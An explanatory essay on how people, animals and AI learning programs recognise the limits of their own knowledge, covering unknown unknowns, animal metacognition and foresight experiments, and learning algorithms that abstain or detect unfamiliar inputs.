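# Whether advanced agents can recognise the limits of their own knowledge and foresight

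## What it means to recognise a limit of one's own knowledge

A man contracts to have a house built and chooses a place for the driveway, where city regulations happen to forbid one. He does not know this, and he does not know that he does not know it, because the possibility of such a rule has never occurred to him. If the builder asked him what was still uncertain, he would mention the weather and the price of timber but not the regulations. The example comes from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, who credit it to the economist Oliver Hart, who had failed to foresee this problem when planning his own home.

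If the man had thought of the regulations but not yet heard from the city, he still would not have known the outcome. But he could have telephoned the planning office, or added a clause to the contract specifying who pays if the city refuses. He can do neither when the possibility has not occurred to him.

The same holds for any agent, meaning anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, whether a person, an animal, a company or an AI system. To say that an agent recognises the limits of its knowledge can mean any of three things:

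- It recognises that it cannot answer a question it is able to pose. Such a question is a *known unknown*.
- It recognises that there are relevant questions it has not conceived. Each of these is an *unknown unknown*, and the agent knows only that its list is incomplete.
- It recognises where the gap lies or how large it is: that the surprises will come from the ground and not the roof, say, or that they will add a fifth to the bill.

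An agent can be good at admitting that it has no answer and still not suspect that there are questions it has failed to ask. Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, describes Charlie, who has an intermittent hearing problem and no idea that he has it. During an episode he hears nothing, so he cannot tell whether it is raining, and if someone asks, he correctly says that he does not know. But he never asks whether something is wrong with his ears, and more practice at admitting ignorance about the rain would not lead him to ask.

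Suspecting a gap in one's knowledge does not reveal what is in it. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that a person knows there is something he is unaware of, but unreasonable that he knows exactly which event it is. Someone building a third house, after two that each produced a surprise, may set money aside without knowing whether the next surprise will be legal or geological, or whether he has set aside enough. His suspicion is a well-founded expectation, not knowledge in the logician's strict sense. Rathke (2026) argues in *Knowing that you do not know everything* that no agent can have such strict knowledge about the completeness of its own knowledge.

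### Where the terms come from

In the 1960s, American weapons builders were distinguishing the problems they knew about from those they had not anticipated, for commercial reasons. According to the official history of defence procurement from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell made this argument in a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association. He argued that contractors can estimate quite precisely the cost of technical problems they are aware of and believe they can solve, but cannot estimate the cost of "unanticipated unknowns" at all. On the C-5A transport aircraft, for instance, brakes of standard carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, and the builders had to develop new ones from beryllium.

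Drake could still say that the trouble was worst when a project moved from defining the contract to engineering development. Every project that the association reviewed had needed substantial technical revision during that development. He therefore had part of the third achievement, since he could say where the trouble would arise but not how large it would be. He was also speaking for an industry that had cost overruns to explain, and it was convenient for that industry to say that nobody could have foreseen them. The estimate for one avionics system of the period, the Mark II, rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968, and the official history attributes part of the increase to avoidable mistakes by the government and its contractors.

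In *unknown unknowns*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Lighter (2011) traced the phrase to the record of a 1969 Senate hearing on defence spending, the earliest example he thought could be confirmed. A snippet apparently from a 1950 social work journal also contains the phrase, but he could not verify the date. By 1969 people in the trade were shortening it to "unk-unk".

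Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. According to CNN's transcript (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered by distinguishing between known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". When another reporter asked whether this was an unknown unknown, he declined to say. It was not one by the definitions above, because a reporter had just asked him about it.

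In *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalls hearing a variant of the phrase "known unknowns" on a missile commission in the late 1990s. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened. That is a mistake about known unknowns, because the briefers knew the question but treated missing information as an answer to it.

Whether something is an unknown unknown also depends on whose knowledge is at issue. Rumsfeld's chief example is the attack of 11 September 2001, which its planners knew about in advance. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the formal literature, gives a clearer example. The owner of a firm knows that a lawsuit might cut the $100 share price by $20, but has never thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. A buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each is unaware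 of a possibility that the other could point out in a single sentence.

### States, credences and forecasts

Decision theorists describe uncertainty with states and events. A *state* is a description of everything relevant to the problem, and an *event* is a set of states. Suppose two questions matter to the man with the driveway: does the ground drain well, and do the regulations allow his plan? Two yes-or-no questions give four states, and the event "the regulations forbid it" consists of two of them. If he never thinks of the regulations, he has only two states, one where the ground drains well and one where it does not, and he cannot construct that event from them. This is how Li models *unawareness*, the lack of a conception of some possibility. A question can therefore be informative even if it conveys no answer. If someone asks the man "have you checked the regulations?", he can now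 consider whether they forbid his plan, though he has learned nothing about what they contain.

A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The man might have a credence of 0.7 that the price of timber will rise. The *expected value* of an act is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If buying timber early saves him $1,000 when the price rises and loses him $500 when it falls, its expected value is 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 500, or $550.

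*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster makes ten predictions with 70% confidence in each and seven come true, the results match the stated confidence. Only four coming true would suggest overconfidence. Ten predictions are a weak test, though, because even if each one independently has a 70% chance of coming true, exactly seven will come true only about 27% of the time.

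A more basic limitation is that calibration concerns only the forecasts an agent makes, not the possibilities it never conceived. The man may be perfectly calibrated about rain and timber, yet his record will contain nothing about the regulations. An agent can also predict well from a false picture of the world. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe whose members pray before dawn each day because they believe the sun would not otherwise rise. Their daily forecast of a sunrise is always right, and because nobody ever skips the prayer, nothing they see contradicts the belief.

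*Realisability* is the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses an agent considers. Suppose someone is sure that a coin is either fair or two-headed, but it lands heads 60% of the time. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, and from then on this person is certain that the coin is fair. Further flips cannot change their mind, because they have no other hypothesis to consider.

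Halpern and colleagues analyse a worse failure, the story of a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start breeding cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more of them than before. In the model, the governor is certain of a causal picture that leaves out breeding. He correctly calculates from this picture that the bounty is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −2, so he pays the bounty, but the actual result is −5.

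The Governor at least finds out that he was wrong, because the snake count differs from what he expected. But an agent of this kind may discard one set of beliefs after another and still act each time as if the current set contained the truth. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who suspects a gap in her knowledge. She assigns each possible act a probability of leading to something she cannot now explain, and makes a single guess at what such a discovery would be worth. She cannot describe the discovery, but she can tell from her probabilities which acts are more likely to lead to one, so she has a rough sense of where the gap lies. The model takes these numbers as given and leaves open whether a real agent could arrive at good ones.

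*Metacognition* is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A candidate in an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers notices that she is unsure of question 12 (monitoring) and leaves it blank (control). Metacognition is well suited to known unknowns, where the question has already been posed, but a question that nobody has asked prompts no such hesitation. *Knowing Isn't Understanding (2026)*, a paper on AI assistants that take the initiative, argues that when an assistant raises an issue that neither it nor its user had yet framed as a question, existing evidence cannot justify the question. The paper therefore recommends that the assistant offer the question as something to explore and commit to very little based on it.

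### Four sources of limits

Agents fall short of knowing things for different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The most familiar limit is missing information. A man waiting for a letter from the city can conceive of both possible answers, but doesn't know which one the letter contains. Sometimes he can put a number on his uncertainty and sometimes he can't. Schipper, building on a distinction by the economist Frank Knight, speaks of *risk* when an agent can assign probabilities to all the relevant possibilities, and of *ambiguity* when the agent can list them but has trouble weighing them. An agent with unawareness leaves some relevant possibilities off the list.

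A list can be short because a person lacks the concepts to extend it or because he isn't paying attention. The man already has the ideas of a city, a rule and a driveway, and has only failed to put them together. Li gives a similar reading of the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that did not bark. Watson knows that the dog was silent but never thinks to ask whether there was an intruder, though he would have answered correctly at once if anyone had asked him. Black holes, an example from the mailing-list exchange that Lighter was answering, are a harder case. Nobody could have drawn a medieval astronomer's attention to them by asking a question, because the physics needed to understand the question did not exist.

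An agent can also fail to know something because its computation is limited. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability (2025)* gives the example of a chess player who knows all the rules but overlooks a checkmate. The rules and the position on the board determine that the checkmate is there, so the player has all the facts he needs, and he need not lack any concept either. Unlike Watson, he may still fail to find the checkmate when asked whether there is one, because there are too many lines of play to search.

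The last source is the world's own unpredictability. *Mastering Uncertainty (2025)* distinguishes ignorance from randomness, such as the roll of a fair die or the decay of a radioactive atom. Halpern and colleagues build the same distinction into their model. Their agent may be unsure which causal laws hold, and evidence can resolve that uncertainty. But chance also sets some of the conditions anew each period, so even an agent who had learnt the laws perfectly would know only the odds of each outcome. In practice the boundary is not always clear. A die looks random to a gambler but much less so to someone with a high-speed camera and a model of how it bounces, while nobody has found a comparable way to predict when an atom will decay.

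Greater intelligence helps with some of these sources more than others. It helps most obviously with computation, as when a stronger chess player finds a checkmate that a weaker one misses, though a problem can grow faster than the power to search it. With missing information, it helps indirectly. A clever agent chooses better what to look up and infers more from the same evidence, as Holmes inferred more than Watson from the dog's silence. But no amount of reasoning will recover the contents of an unopened letter if nothing else within reach depends on them. When an outcome depends on real chance, a more intelligent agent can estimate the odds better and take better precautions, but it still can't know the outcome in advance.

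Concepts are the difficult case. Minds do acquire new ones, and a more capable mind might acquire them faster and check its lists more thoroughly. Philosophers disagree about whether any kind of mind can acquire every concept it would need, and some hold that for each kind there are concepts it can never acquire. Greater capability also creates new gaps in an agent's knowledge, because an agent that can do more brings about situations it has no experience of. For example, the cobra breeders went into business only because the Governor could pay them.

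## What other animals detect about their own ignorance and about possible futures

Other animals cannot say that they don't know an answer, so experimenters offer them a choice that turns out better for an animal that can tell when it doesn't know. The animal may decline a test, look for the missing information before it answers, or bet on an answer it has already given. These experiments all concern known unknowns, because the experimenter has set the question. Other experiments test whether animals prepare for more than one possible future.

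### Declining, looking and betting

In an *escape task*, or uncertain-response task, an animal can refuse a trial and take a modest but certain reward instead. Robert Hampton published the best-known version in 2001, using two rhesus monkeys. *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) describes the procedure. A monkey saw a clip-art picture on a touchscreen. After a delay, it could choose on some trials whether to take a memory test, while on others it had to take the test, which required picking out the picture it had seen from among others. A right answer earned a favourite food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test always earned a food the monkey liked less.

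Hampton reasoned that a monkey able to tell whether it still remembered the picture would decline the test more often after long delays, because it had had more time to forget. It would also score better on tests it chose than on tests it had to take, because the forced tests would include those it would have declined. One monkey met these criteria under every condition, and the other met them in all but one case. Hampton also ran trials in which he showed no picture, leaving nothing to remember, and the monkeys tended to decline those tests too.

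Foote and Crystal adapted the design for rats. A rat heard a noise of 2 to 8 seconds and had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. Noises near the middle of the range, at 3.62 and 4.42 seconds, were the hardest to classify. A correct press earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining the test earned three. Like the monkeys, the rats declined hard trials more often and scored worse on them when they could not decline. But guessing between two levers also earns three pellets on average (0.5 × 6), so a rat that recognised it was guessing would gain no extra food by declining, though its supply would be steadier.

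Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced the *tubes task* with chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. An experimenter put a reward into one of two tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The subject had to touch the right tube on the first attempt, but could bend down and look through the tubes beforehand. *Metacognition in dogs* (Belger and Bräuer, 2018) reports that all the groups bent down more often when the screen had blocked their view. Later studies found the same pattern in bonobos and gorillas, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024).

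An animal could produce that pattern by searching until it sees food and then reaching for it, so Call varied the circumstances. When he shook the tubes so that the food rattled, apes that could use the sound looked less often, even though they had not seen the food. When looking took more effort, the apes cut out unnecessary looks but kept most of the necessary ones. They also looked more when the food was better or when more time had passed since the hiding. Call compared this to the way people re-check a bag for a passport but not for a tram ticket. However, after finding all the other tubes empty, the apes usually looked inside the last one instead of choosing it by elimination. Their checking seems to depend on what they have seen or heard and much less on what they could have worked out.

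Two studies gave opposite results on whether dogs check for food when they haven't seen where it was hidden. In the earlier study, by Bräuer, Call and Tomasello, dogs pressed a lever to choose between two boxes, and could first look or sniff through a window in each. They rarely did so, even when they had not seen where the food went, and then they chose no better than chance. Belger and Bräuer suspected that the training had taught the dogs to press the lever without checking. They instead hid food or a favourite toy behind one of two V-shaped fences, where a dog could look or sniff through a gap at the corner before walking round. The first of their three experiments used 48 dogs. *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)* (Lambert and Osvath, 2020) reports that these dogs checked more often when they had not seen the hiding, and more often for better food, but that a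 longer delay made no difference.

Lambert and Osvath's five ravens looked into at least one tube on 93% of the trials in which they had just watched the food go in. They looked fewer times on those trials, about 1.5 times on average compared with 2.2 when they had not seen the food go in. The high rate does not show that the birds were unsure where the food was, because they may have checked only because looking takes very little effort.

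The remaining method is the *confidence bet*, in which the animal answers first and then stakes something on the answer. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, describes the version that Kornell, Son and Terrace gave to rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw six pictures one at a time and then nine together, only one of which had been among the six. It touched the one it judged familiar and then chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. Before being shown which answers were right, the monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

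### Simpler explanations

An animal might do all this by associative learning, in which it learns which action is rewarded after which stimulus. A rat could learn that declining after a middling noise brings the most reward, without detecting anything about itself. Researchers have tried to rule this out by giving animals new tasks and pictures, where old associations should not help, and by delaying rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that the animal cannot link each one to a particular choice. Monkeys have still declined the hard trials. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple association cannot fully explain the primate results.

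Crystal is less satisfied, although his own rats were among the successes. A model that David Smith and colleagues published in 2008, which involves no self-monitoring, changed his mind. In an example with invented numbers, the noises range from 0 (clearly short) to 10 (clearly long). The rat's tendency to press "short" is e^(−d/2), where d is the distance of the noise from 0, and its tendency to press "long" falls off in the same way from 10. A noise that sounds like 1 produces a tendency of 0.61 to press "short", while one that sounds like 5 produces a tendency of only 0.08 to press either lever. Declining has a constant strength of 0.2, only because it has always brought some reward, and the strongest tendency wins. The rat therefore declines every noise that sounds to it like a value between about 3.2 and 6.8.

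The same model produces the gap in accuracy. A noise does not sound exactly the same each time, and a short one that happens to sound like 5.5 would lead the rat to the wrong answer. A rat that is free to decline will decline that trial, so the mistake never enters its score, while a rat that has to answer makes the mistake. With a fading memory in place of the noise, the model also reproduces Hampton's results, including those from the trials without a picture.

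The model shows that an animal doesn't have to represent its own ignorance to behave as these animals did. In the memory version, however, the animal compares the strength of its own memory with a fixed threshold. It therefore detects a missing answer in the sense that it acts differently when the answer is missing, which is enough to avoid bad guesses.

A recent experiment on birds shows why the forced trials matter. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) hid a bird's favourite food under one of two red cups, then shuffled the cups once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. A blue cup held the bird's second-favourite food, and the bird could lift only one cup. Each of the seven jays had about 44 trials of each kind. Three of them, Dolci, Jaylo and Poe, took the blue cup on 71% to 75% of hard trials and 7%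 to 38% of easy ones. When these three chose a red cup on a hard trial, they were right at least 80% of the time.

The results do not rule out that a jay merely learned to take the blue cup after a long shuffle. Loconsole and colleagues argue that such a bird would have opted out consistently and scored at chance when it did not. But a bird that was good at following the cups, and took the blue cup on a random three-quarters of the hard trials, would also have scored about 80% on the rest. Forced trials, in which a bird cannot opt out, could expose such a bird because it would do just as well on them, but this experiment had none. The numbers are also small, since Dolci attempted only 12 of the hard trials and got ten right. The other four jays opted out less, and three of them were right less than half the time on the hard trials they attempted. Those three had the most reason to opt out,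 unless they preferred an even chance of their favourite food to the certainty of the other food.

Another rival explanation is *response competition*. An animal that doesn't know the answer may not be strongly drawn to any particular tube or picture, so it chooses the additional option by default. Hampton's procedure avoids this problem because his monkeys had to accept or decline the test before the pictures appeared. Confidence bets also avoid it because the animal bets after responding, though it may then be judging by how long it hesitated. In the jay experiment, the safe cup stood beside the others, so response competition remains possible.

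Call's apes looked into tubes more when the reward was better. This also counts against the idea that apes look only when they lack the urge to choose, since a better treat should strengthen that urge and reduce the looking. Subias and colleagues still advise caution, because an ape may simply enjoy seeing good food.

None of these controls rules out the explanation that the philosopher Peter Carruthers favours. He argues that the animal may be assessing how risky an action is, or reacting to a feeling such as anxiety or curiosity, without being aware that it lacks knowledge. On this account, a monkey that has forgotten the picture declines the test because it feels uneasy. It is hard to see how a choice experiment could distinguish this from metacognition, since the monkey would feel uneasy on exactly the trials where it has forgotten the picture.

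### Feeling unsure and knowing that one is unsure

The psychologist Josef Perner describes the difficulty as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A thirsty animal can drink without thinking that it is thirsty. Similarly, an animal might be uncertain, and behave sensibly as a result, without representing itself as uncertain.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of metacognition. In *procedural metacognition*, feelings of knowing, confidence or doubt guide behaviour without requiring concepts. In *declarative metacognition*, the agent uses concepts to attribute knowledge and belief to itself, as it might to someone else, and can form the thought "I do not know where the food is". Carruthers questions whether the procedural kind should count as metacognition. The procedural kind would be enough for the known unknowns in these experiments, but the thought "there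 are things I have never considered" requires a concept of considering things.

Brain studies give some support for the procedural kind in monkeys. Subias and colleagues describe several studies of monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. The monkeys' judgements about their memory or perception no longer matched how good it was, so a monkey could have the answer and still behave as if it did not. Monkeys with intact brains also misjudge themselves. In matching tasks, for instance, the similarity of the pictures can make them too confident or not confident enough, regardless of how well they remember. These errors would be surprising if a weak memory directly caused monkeys to decline a test. They suggest that a separate process estimates how well the monkey is doing and can get the estimate wrong, but they are not evidence that the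 monkey has a concept of memory.

Researchers disagree about how much more to infer. Hampton (2019) holds that some monkey behaviour appears to depend on introspection of private mental states. Crystal (2019) calls for an explicit computational model of metacognition, so that experimenters can look for results that it predicts and rival explanations do not. He also objects to settling the matter by declaring a consensus.

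Two experiments come closer to showing reflection in chimpanzees. O'Madagain and colleagues showed chimpanzees and children two boxes, one holding a larger reward. After a subject had chosen, the experimenters turned the boxes so that the rewards were seen through lenses that made them look bigger or smaller. When this view contradicted the first choice, the chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked in from the top before deciding, but the three-year-olds did not. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), chimpanzees who had formed a belief about where food was changed their minds when the evidence for another place was stronger and kept to their choice when it was weaker. The paper interprets this as an explicit weighing of evidence. If so, chimpanzees can recognise that one of their beliefs has come into doubt, which is more than noticing that they don't know something. Even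 so, they were choosing between places the experimenter had put in front of them.

### Preparing for two possible futures

Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf devised a simple test of foresight, which Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018) describe in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes*. An experimenter drops a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y and secretly controls which of the two exits it falls from. A child watches six drops and then has 12 chances to catch the ball, which otherwise rolls away. Only a child with a hand under each exit can be sure of catching it.

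Most four-year-olds covered both exits from the first trial onwards. All the two-year-olds and many three-year-olds began by covering only one, and many of those who later used both hands went back to using one. The original study also tested three chimpanzees and five orangutans. None covered both exits on the first trial. One chimpanzee did so on 34 of 84 trials, but not consistently.

A subject who covers both exits of the forked tube acts as if she knows she cannot tell which outcome will happen. One who covers a single exit may be treating a guess as the only possible future, or may just find it difficult to use two hands at once. To test this, Redshaw and colleagues gave 32 children aged two and a half both the forked tube and a pair of straight tubes, down which two balls fell together. The right action was the same in each case, but the children were much more likely to use both hands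 when both balls were certain to arrive.

Lambert and Osvath had run a similar comparison with chimpanzees. The animals covered two exits on 24.4% of trials when two rewards fell at once, but on only 3.4% when a single reward could come down either of two tubes. Physical awkwardness probably explains some of the failure, since the chimpanzees usually used one hand even when two would have caught both rewards, but it does not explain the sevenfold difference between the conditions.

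Jan Engelmann and colleagues therefore looked for an action that would suit chimpanzees better, in a study published in 2023. They put food on two tilting platforms, and a falling stone would knock the food out of reach unless the chimpanzee held the platform steady. The stone fell through a forked tube leading to both platforms in the test condition, and through a straight tube leading to only one in the control condition. The chimpanzees steadied both platforms on 72% of test trials and 49% of control trials.

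Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, reply that on half of the control trials the chimpanzees held a platform that was in no danger, so holding two platforms need not reflect any reasoning about possibilities. The extra 23 percentage points could have arisen because the chimpanzees wanted both the left-hand food and the right-hand food, and paid more attention to both when a tube pointed at each, without thinking that the stone would fall on either the left or the right. In response, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, agree that there is no straightforward litmus test for this ability in subjects without language.

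It may also matter whether the uncertain event has already happened. Engelmann et al. (2021) compare a die not yet thrown with one that has landed out of sight, and point out that human adults find the first harder to reason about. In their experiment, chimpanzees could pull two ropes to reach two boxes. They pulled both more often when the food was hidden in one of two opaque boxes than when they knew where it was. The food was already in one of the boxes, so this is evidence that chimpanzees allow for their own missing information, but only indirect evidence that they imagine alternative futures.

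Apes mostly failed the forked tube for ten years, but in 2026 Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues reported much better results from a different group of chimpanzees, 21 adults at a sanctuary in Uganda, in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*. Eleven of them covered both exits at least once in their first session of 18 trials. Four did so on at least half the trials, and one did so every time. Previous experience with Engelmann's platforms does not explain these results, because most of the animals without that experience also covered both exits at some point. The chimpanzees covered both exits more often after being tested in pairs, with a companion who might take the food, and the improvement lasted when they were alone again.

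The apparatus may have helped, because Warren and colleagues fixed the tube to the enclosure bars, with the exits lower and further apart than before, so that the animals could sit comfortably and lean on it. There was only one piece of food, so wanting two things at once cannot explain the result. However, a chimpanzee may simply like to reach for any opening that sometimes produces food, whatever it expects to happen next. The experiment could not rule this out because it had no condition in which the animal knew which exit the food would come from.

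Elephants face a different physical problem because they have only one trunk. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, tested 12 elephants in Thailand with a forked tube. An elephant could cover both exits by curling its trunk into a scoop. Eight elephants did this at least once, but only one, Nammei, did it repeatedly. She first covered both exits after 205 trials. In her 192 solo trials from then on, she covered both exits 89 times and got the food 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% she could expect from covering one exit.

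Hope and colleagues think Nammei most likely learned by trial and error that scooping got her food. They are also cautious about what to conclude from the elephants that never adopted the scoop. When the food fell on the side away from the tip of her trunk, Nammei caught it less than half the time. Even if she had caught everything that fell at the tip, scooping would have got her the food on only about 74% of trials. The reward was also just a small piece of apple, for an animal that can weigh three tonnes. An elephant that fully understood the tube might well have kept its trunk under one exit. The elephants did switch sides less as the experiment went on, but they would also have done so if they had settled on a favourite side for no good reason.

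### Planning for a need not yet felt

The forked-tube test requires an animal to prepare only a few seconds ahead, and the animal wants the food throughout. Some psychologists think this is the limit of other animals' foresight. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. An ape could therefore work for food when hungry, but would not prepare for tomorrow's hunger when full.

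The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from birds that store food. In 2007 Raby and colleagues taught western scrub-jays that they would get breakfast in one room and none in another. One evening the birds could store food in either room, and they stored more in the room where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Sceptics answered that a jay might store food there simply because it associated the room with hunger, without anticipating anything. The birds might also have been somewhat hungry when they stored the food.

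Later experiments tested whether jays store food for future wants that conflict with their present ones. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses its appetite for that food but not for others. Correia and colleagues, and later Cheke and Clayton, used this to make birds tired of one food when they stored and tired of another when they recovered their stores. According to Hope and colleagues' summary, the birds stored the food they would want later, even when they wanted a different one at the time.

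This is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the hypothesis. But the jays went through the arrangement more than once, so they could have learned which stores turned out to be worth having. Storing food is also a specialised behaviour in jays, and their success at it may not carry over to other problems. Great apes prepare more broadly, choosing suitable tools and keeping them for later, but an ape that wants the food both now and later does not have to foresee a change in its desires. The dispute is now about how the jays provide for a later want, and no longer about whether they can.

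### The story of the *Sphex* wasp

The standard example of an animal unaware of its own limits is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. A female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the nest, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is below, she pulls it back to the entrance and inspects the nest again. In the usual telling, she does this however many times the experimenter moves the cricket. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as a picture of mindless routine. They also used it to raise questions about human minds, but that further inference needs its own argument.

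*The Sphex Story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published his observations in 1879. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the inspection some forty times, but when he tried the trick on another colony, the wasps inspected the nest two or three times and then took the cricket straight in. Experiments over the following century also gave mixed results. Writers who retold the story mostly left these results out and presented the endless repetition as a fact about wasps in general.

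Even if a wasp rechecked her burrow every time someone moved her cricket, this would not prove much about what she can detect. An intruder may enter the burrow while she is away, and another look takes only a few seconds. Like the ravens that kept peering into tubes, she may be following a policy that takes little effort and is usually sensible, and that seems stupid only when the cricket is moved repeatedly.

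### Why these tests do not reach unknown unknowns

Great apes and rhesus monkeys detect when an answer is missing, and rats, dogs and some jays probably do as well. Here "detect" means only that the missing answer itself changes what they do, whatever they may feel or think about it. In all these experiments, however, a person chose the question, built the apparatus and let the animal learn what could happen. A chimpanzee at the forked tube, for example, has already watched food come out of each exit, so it is aware of both possibilities even though it may be unsure which exit comes next.

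To show that an animal suspects its own concepts are incomplete, an experimenter would need behaviour that makes sense only as preparation for something the animal has never conceived. Suppose monkeys kept a larger reserve of food in an enclosure where new kinds of trouble kept occurring. They might expect trouble they cannot imagine, or they might just have become nervous there. Carruthers's objection is stronger here than in the memory tests, where the experimenter at least knows what the monkey has forgotten and can compare its choices with that.

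Limits of foresight should be easier to study. An experimenter could make events predictable a minute ahead but not an hour ahead, then test whether animals bet less on the distant ones. That would show whether they can tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones. None of the experiments described here did this. The forked-tube test always involves the same delay of a few seconds, and the caching studies measured what the jays stored but not how much they trusted their expectations.

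Animals' failure to show such abilities is weak evidence that they lack them. Dogs failed with levers but succeeded with fences. Most apes failed the forked tube until Warren and colleagues mounted it differently and tried it with other chimpanzees. If an animal with some ability passes a given test 30% of the time, because the apparatus is awkward or the reward dull, and an animal without it passes 5% of the time by luck, then someone who began with a credence of 50% that the animal has the ability should lower it only to about 42% after one failure. A person who took Hampton's memory test would produce much the same results as his monkeys, and the test would give her no way to show that she knows there are things she has never thought of.

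## How well AI systems tell what they know from what they do not

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions in words, which they cannot do with a monkey or a jay. They can also inspect the numbers inside the model that led to each answer. With simpler learning programs, researchers can even prove how often these will be wrong, given certain assumptions.

### Learning without ever guessing

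*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a kind of learning program that never has to guess. An opponent asks it a series of questions and may make them as difficult as possible. The program must answer each one to within a set margin of error or reply "I don't know", in which case it then sees the true answer. A single wrong answer fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must stay below a set level. The program may reply "I don't know" only a limited number of times, because otherwise it could pass by never answering.

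Suppose that exactly one of eight switches controls a lamp, and the program has to predict whether a given switch will light it. The program starts with eight hypotheses, one for each switch. When someone asks about switch 1, the first hypothesis predicts light and the other seven predict darkness, so the program replies "I don't know". Someone then flips the switch and the lamp stays dark, which eliminates the first hypothesis. The program gives the same reply whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree, and the true answer then eliminates at least one of them. It can therefore say "I don't know" at most seven times before a single hypothesis remains.

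This guarantee depends on realisability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose the bulb has burnt out, so that none of the eight is true. The program outputs "I don't know" for each of the first seven switches, and the lamp stays dark each time, which leaves only the eighth hypothesis. The program then predicts with complete confidence that switch 8 will light the lamp. This prediction is wrong, and the program never corrects it, because it receives the true answer only after outputting "I don't know".

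A program of this kind can discover that its list of hypotheses is incomplete if an answer eliminates every one that remains. This cannot happen when the only possible answers are yes and no, because the program asks for the truth only when some of its hypotheses predict "yes" and others predict "no", so at least one survives either answer. The program could discover the omission only from a result that no hypothesis allowed for, such as a flickering lamp.

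When the assumption does hold, knowing what it doesn't know helps an agent explore. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network without knowing what each link costs. It first takes the shortest route, which costs 13. An ordinary statistical estimate puts the other two routes at 14 each, so an agent that trusts the estimate keeps to the first route forever. A "knows what it knows" program works out that its data determine the cost of one alternative but not the other, so it tries the other and finds that it costs only 12.

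A program that may never be wrong can have to answer "don't know" a very large number of times while it learns. If the task is to learn which of 40 yes-or-no conditions must all hold for some result to occur, a program that may guess can learn this with at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^20 (about a million) "don't knows".

Later researchers tried to do without realisability, the assumption that the truth is on the program's list of rules. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) replaces the guarantee of accuracy with a limit on *regret*, the difference between the program's losses and those of the best rule available to it. Limiting regret is a sensible aim when the truth may not be on the list, but a program whose available rules are all bad can have low regret and still be wrong most of the time.

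### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A program might learn to detect when an input is unlike anything in its training data, instead of relying on a complete list. This is called *out-of-distribution detection*. For example, a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can have a third category for everything else. It should put a photograph of a fox there even if its training data included no foxes. It only has to detect that the photograph is unlike those it was trained on, which doesn't require the concept of a fox.

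Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their 2022 paper on when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They proved that, in general, no single method approaches the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar input as the training data grow.

The simplest obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar things can look the same. Suppose a program has been trained only on photographs of an edible mushroom species, and a poisonous species looks identical in photographs. The program should label all these mushrooms as familiar in a forest where the poisonous species is absent, but if nine in ten are poisonous, it does best to label them all as unfamiliar. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so the program cannot learn from them which policy to adopt, however many it has.

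Fang and colleagues also proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is sometimes impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. For the standard neural networks they studied, a program can learn to do this without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is, enough training data will include every familiar input, so anything else must be new. This helps very little in practice, since even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions.

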